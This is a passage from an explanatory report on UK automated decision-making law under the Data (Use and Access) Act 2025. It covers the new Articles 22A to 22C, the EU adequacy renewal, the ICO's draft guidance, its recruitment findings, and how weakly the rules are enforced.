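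**The burden moves to the individual.** Most safeguards help only the people who use them, while a prohibition also protects those who never complain. The rejected tenant has to notice that software made the decision, find time to challenge it and know what to say, probably while looking for another flat. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs an algorithm-auditing consultancy, told Computer Weekly that human oversight is mainly about accountability and liability, because people harmed by an automated mistake often struggle to get redress.

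The government answers that controllers must provide the safeguards in every case, and Article 22C does require controllers to have them in place whether or not anyone complains. But people must still act for themselves to make representations, obtain human intervention or contest a decision. The old law relied on the same steps once an exception applied, but the objection is right that the protection that came before them has changed.

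It matters more if the regulator rarely steps in. According to the European Commission, the ICO had received about 40,000 complaints a year since mid-2021 and had issued 12 fines and 12 enforcement notices over the whole period. These figures cover all of data protection, not just ADM, but they suggest that few people can expect the ICO to punish a controller on their behalf.

**Ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data.** If the letting agent removes its question about illness, its software may still mark the man down for an eight-month gap in employment, which he spent having cancer treatment. His illness would then count against him even though the model never received a diagnosis.

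Article 22B doesn't clearly cover this. In 2022 the CJEU held that a spouse's name could count as data about sexual orientation if readers could deduce the person's orientation from it. A UK court might apply similar reasoning to an employer or agent that deliberately infers illness. But an employment gap is weaker evidence, because people stop work for many reasons. The argument is even harder to make if the software only applies a correlation and nobody infers anything about health.

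The government can correctly reply that discrimination law applies whatever data a controller uses. The tenant might have a claim under the Equality Act 2010, but he would have to discover the pattern first. Public Law Project's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport’s consultation* (2021) endorsed a clearer solution, an amendment declaring unlawful any data processing that leads to a breach of the Equality Act. In 2022 the government also planned a new condition allowing organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI, which could have helped to expose such proxies. Section 80 contains neither measure, so the Act's wording supports the objection.

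**Ministers gain wide powers.** The government argues that ministers need flexibility so the law can keep up with technology. To use the powers, ministers must consult the ICO and obtain Parliament's approval, and they cannot change the text of Article 22C. In *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the EDPB welcomed the power to add safeguards but found the scope of the powers over definitions "unclear".

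Ministers could weaken Article 22C without changing its text. They cannot remove the right to human intervention from it, but they could make regulations declaring that a quick check by an employee counts as meaningful involvement, or that rejecting a tenant is not a significant decision. Either declaration would take the decision outside Article 22C, so none of the four safeguards would apply. Parliament could refuse to approve the regulations, but it normally votes on them as a whole and cannot amend them. The police version goes further by allowing regulations to amend the definitions in section 50A itself.

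A minister could equally use these powers to protect people, for example by ruling that a check lasting a few seconds is never meaningful. The objection is right about what the Act permits, but it isn't a sound prediction of what ministers will do.

**Benefit claimants and migrants have the most to lose.** A rejected tenant can try another agent, but only the government can grant a benefit or a visa. The Home Office has already used an algorithm to assess visa applications, and the home secretary agreed to stop using it after campaigners challenged it.

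Public Law Project argued that Article 22 "or something like it" was essential for human oversight of public decisions, but it wanted clearer wording that would also cover decisions where human involvement is only nominal. Article 22A partly provides this. But a public body no longer has to show that the law required or authorised an automated decision based on ordinary data. Decisions about disability benefits usually involve health data, so Article 22B still applies to them. The state can meet that article's conditions more easily than a letting agent can, because it can pass the necessary law and point to a public interest. The ban on using recognised legitimate interests doesn't help claimants, since public authorities can't use that ground for their tasks anyway.

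The government again replies that the safeguards apply to public bodies too. Migrants face a further difficulty because the Home Office can restrict some of their data rights, including access to their own data, where using those rights would prejudice immigration control. It must justify each restriction case by case. The new articles do not single out claimants or migrants for worse treatment, but both groups depend on safeguards operated by the department that made the decision.

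### How the EU judged the change

The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, meaning "essentially equivalent" to its own. On 19 December 2025, after studying the new Act, the Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the UK. The decision will expire on 27 December 2031 unless the Commission extends it, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law.

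The European Commission gave two main reasons for accepting the changes to automated decision-making. First, people keep a right to human intervention in all significant automated decisions, whether or not the data are sensitive. Second, the UK rules are unlikely to affect data collected in the EU, because the company that collected them will typically make any automated decision itself, under EU law. The second reason has no bearing on how well the law protects people in the UK.

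The Commission's decision also appears to be wrong in stating that the Act gives the intelligence services "the same definition" of automated decisions as Article 22A. The statutory test for those services is only whether a human had an opportunity to influence the outcome. Campaigners and UK data protection experts had already pointed out factual errors in the draft, according to *UK adequacy decision* by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. EDRi called the draft "rather complacent" and read the EDPB's opinion as finding that the Commission had understated the risk of ministers using their powers to move further from EU law. The EDPB had asked for a fuller assessment of the new approach to ADM, which it noted "has yet to be tested in practice". These concerns "did not prevent renewal, but they shaped the conditions attached to it", according to the University of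 East Anglia's law school.

Breaking the EU's own prohibition can still lead to a large fine. In 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement and the company had not properly informed the drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Under the UK's new articles, a regulator could not object to similar deactivations merely because they were automated, unless they involved special category data or relied on a recognised legitimate interest. Otherwise, it would have to show that the company lacked the required safeguards or had broken another data protection rule.

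## What must people now be told about an automated decision, and are they told?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the ban on automated decisions but also added a duty to inform people about them. Article 22C keeps the three safeguards of the old Article 22 and adds a new first one, which requires the controller to give people "information about decisions" it has taken about them through automated decision-making.

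In 2020, a loan applicant generally had to ask to learn anything about her own case. The main exception was for decisions authorised by a specific law, because section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required written notice that a computer had made them. The 2025 Act repealed section 14 and now requires information about every significant automated decision, whether or not the person asks.

### Does "information about decisions" mean an explanation?

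The ICO thinks controllers must explain the individual decision, not simply repeat their privacy notice. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), covers the new safeguards. It tells controllers to provide "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" and to explain how they reached the decision and what effect it has.

But Parliament did not use the word "explanation" in Article 22C, although it appears in Recital 71. A lender might therefore send one sentence, "Our automated system refused your application on 3 March", and argue that this is information about a decision.

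The wording partly supports the ICO. Article 22C concerns decisions already "taken", so the timing argument that Wachter and colleagues made about Articles 13 and 14 does not work here. The lender's one sentence would still satisfy Article 22C if read literally. The better argument against it, which the CJEU accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, is that people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A UK court would probably require some reasons, but it is much harder to predict how detailed they must be.

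The ICO's draft is also inconsistent about whether controllers have to explain individual decisions. The regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In the draft, controllers "should" explain how and why they reached the decision about the specific person, but in the next paragraph they "must" give a concise explanation of its rationale. The draft uses only "should" for naming the factors that contributed. Unless the ICO fixes this in the final version, a lender that wants to disclose little can quote the weaker sentences.

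The 2025 Act therefore strengthened the duty to inform, and probably the duty to explain, while allowing more decisions to be automated.

### Three moments for giving information

The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) identifies three points at which a controller must tell people about ADM.

| When | Source of the duty | What the controller must provide |
|---|---|---|
| It collects the data | Articles 13 and 14 | The fact that it uses ADM, meaningful information about the logic, and the likely consequences |
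| The person asks for access | Article 15 | The same details; the ICO adds that it "should" cover automated decisions already taken about her |
| It takes the decision | Article 22C | Information about that decision |

The ICO gives the example of an online retailer that offers credit. When customers sign up, the retailer tells them that it will analyse their past behaviour and transactions and run a credit check. It later shows short notices when it uses particular purchases to calculate their credit terms. This information is useful, but it doesn't explain why the retailer refused a particular customer, which only the third duty clearly requires.

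Schedule 6 to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made only a small change to Articles 13 to 15. They still require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but now for decisions that require safeguards under Article 22C instead of decisions under the old Article 22. The Schedule also applies the general rules on clear communication and response times to the new articles, and keeps breaches in the highest band of fines. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

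The ICO's draft is more cautious about access requests than the CJEU, which found that Article 15 itself gives people a right to an explanation of their individual result. The difference matters most to people who received their decision before 5 February 2026, because they cannot rely on Article 22C.

### What the refused applicant should receive

The ICO uses a loan to illustrate the new duty. It says an applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A refusal that followed the draft might read:

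> Our software refused your application for a £5,000 loan. No member of staff looked at it. The software built a profile of you from your application form and six years of records from a credit reference agency. The main risk factors were two missed payments last year and a credit card close to its limit. You can reply to this email to send us more information, ask for a person to review the refusal, or challenge it.

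If the missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name, she now knows what to correct. If they are hers, she knows why the lender refused her but not what would have changed the result. In its draft, the ICO does not ask for a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU suggested that one might be enough.

She then has three ways to respond. She can make representations, which means giving her side and supplying facts the system missed. She can obtain human intervention, which is a review by someone who can change the result. The ICO says this reviewer should be suitably trained, see all the relevant data the system used and consider her new evidence. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister responsible for the bill in the Lords, wrote in January 2025 that the reviewer should be competent and have the authority to correct a wrongful outcome. She can also contest the decision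 through a challenge or appeal process. The ICO expects many people to do all three at once.

The lender must act without undue delay and within one month. It can take another two months if the request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. A rejected tenant would have lost the flat long before three months had passed. The ICO tells controllers to consider how far people can reverse the effects of a decision in the time available, but it sets no shorter deadline for urgent cases.

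In its draft, the ICO says the lender should record how the reviewer reconsidered the case, but does not specifically require the lender to send the applicant the reviewer's reasons. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the lender could argue that a person has now made the decision and that Article 22C no longer requires any information about it.

If the lender ignores her, she can use the data protection complaints process that every controller has had to operate since 19 June 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *No, you don't need a web form for data complaints*). The lender must acknowledge her complaint within 30 days, make reasonable enquiries and tell her the outcome.

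### When a person takes part in the decision

If a loan officer was meaningfully involved in refusing a loan, the applicant has none of the Article 22C safeguards. She can still ask for a copy of her data, but only the voluntary 2020 guidance recommends explaining such decisions.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out how to tell whether human involvement is meaningful:

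- **Timing:** the person reviews the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it.
- **Authority:** they have the discretion to alter the result.
- **Training:** they understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- **Evidence:** they take account of the relevant data and factors.
- **Every case:** they do this for each decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement at all.

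A warning for lateness is not a solely automated decision if an HR manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as enough human involvement. A bank's decisions on credit limits are still solely automated if software sets the limits and staff look at a case only after the customer complains.

In the ICO's view, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a human does not make a "decision", so it also falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO gives the harmless example of a shop whose software rejects the types of payment card the shop has chosen not to accept. But an employer could use the same reasoning for a form that automatically rejects everyone without a degree. Article 22A contains no express exception for simple rules, and the ICO's reading could mean that organisations don't have to explain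 the systems that are easiest to explain.

A more common worry is that human review will be nominal. For example, software might rank 500 job applicants and a recruiter might approve the top 20 without opening the other applications. The employer could then call the software "decision support" and tell the other 480 nothing about how they were rejected.

The rejections are legally automated, whatever the employer calls them, because the recruiter did not consider each case. Article 22C therefore applies. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own process falls within the rules. If it wrongly decides that the process does not, the candidates receive no notice and have little reason to suspect a mistake. Until somebody investigates, a careless employer can avoid the expense of both proper review and proper explanations, while an honest one has to pay for one or the other.

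### What the ICO found in recruitment

The best evidence that employers make automated decisions without meaningful human involvement comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a report published with the draft guidance. More than 30 employers volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely" making such decisions, and that they needed more safeguards than they appeared to have.

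Many of these employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The ICO also wanted them to do more than give general information about a tool or refer candidates to another company's privacy policy. It said candidates should know when an employer uses automation, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards protect them. It accepted that too much detail about a tool's logic could help candidates "game the system".

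The report was not an audit, and the ICO did not say how many employers it meant by "many". Its *Key findings* chapter names no employers or tools and does not cover what happened to candidates. Because the employers volunteered, they may have been more confident about their practices than others, in which case the problem could be worse elsewhere.

The ICO finished collecting its evidence before the new articles took effect, so the report cannot show whether anyone is complying with the new information duty. It does suggest that many employers had not fully applied the stricter old rules.

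The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about job candidates. All 16 committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), but this does not show that candidates now get better explanations.

The ICO had also commissioned *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), for which Revealing Reality held online focus groups with 33 job seekers. Participants were generally comfortable with software filtering CVs but warier of online behavioural assessments, and they wanted to know when employers used automation. Such a small sample can help identify people's concerns, but it can't show how common they are.

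### How common is ADM?

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, collects figures from several surveys:

| Finding | Original source |
|---|---|
| 1% of businesses handling digitised personal data used ADM in 2024, and 10% of large ones did | The government's UK Business Data Survey |
| 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input | The government's tracker survey of attitudes to data and AI |
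| 75% of financial firms used AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions | The Bank of England's 2024 survey |

The 1% figure is probably too low because it depends on businesses recognising their own ADM, which many employers in the recruitment study apparently failed to do. The impact assessment notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that true ADM is rare because people remain involved. The ICO's recruitment report, published in the same month, gives good reason to doubt that inference.

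In the financial figures, by contrast, most of the 55% may involve enough human judgement to fall outside Article 22C, since only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous.

Central government also has a public register of algorithmic tools. Since 2024, departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. The register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for scoring the risk of Universal Credit claims and choosing tax investigations.

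The register is a limited source of explanations. The requirement does not cover local councils or police forces, although both make decisions with serious effects. The register also describes tools rather than individual cases, so a claimant can learn that the Department for Work and Pensions uses a risk score, but not whether the score delayed her payment. She depends on the department to tell her that, and Article 22C may not require it to do so if officials treat the score as advice to a human decision-maker.

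### Who makes controllers comply?

A person who gets no explanation can go to court or complain to the ICO. Complaining is cheaper, but campaigners say it rarely leads to anything. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* states that the regulator took "regulatory action" in one of 25,582 complaints in 2024, and reports that more than 70 organisations and experts have demanded an inquiry. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported a threat of legal action over thousands of complaints that the ICO had allegedly ignored. Critics compared the ICO's new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

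The ICO blames its backlog on a lack of money, warning that it did not have the resources to deal with "unprecedented" demand (Civil Service World, *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds*, 2026). That may explain the backlog, but it does not help an applicant whose lender refuses to answer.

The figure of one in 25,582 covers all data protection complaints but excludes work the ICO starts itself. One example of that work, the recruitment study, found problems that rejected candidates could hardly have discovered alone. More inspections would probably do more good against hidden automation than faster handling of complaints, though the ICO would need money for both.

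### The code of practice

The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Part 5 of the 2025 Act lets ministers require such codes, and the government used this power in regulations (SI 2026/425) that came into force on 12 May 2026. Arnold & Porter expect the code to take effect in 2027.

The ICO's forthcoming code will have more legal weight than the 2020 guidance. Section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Part 5 The Information Commissioner*, 2018) requires courts and the ICO to take a code into account where it is relevant. But breaking the code does not by itself make a controller liable, so the minister Ian Murray described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" in a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). If the code stated clearly that Article 22C requires reasons for the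 individual decision, a lender that sent a notice without them would have to persuade a judge that the ICO was wrong.

Neither the code nor the final ADM guidance has been published. Consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter reported that the final version would follow that summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page later gave the date as "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and ADM as "forthcoming". Courts need only consider a code for events while it is in force, so people who receive automated refusals before the code takes effect will have to rely on the wording of Article 22C.
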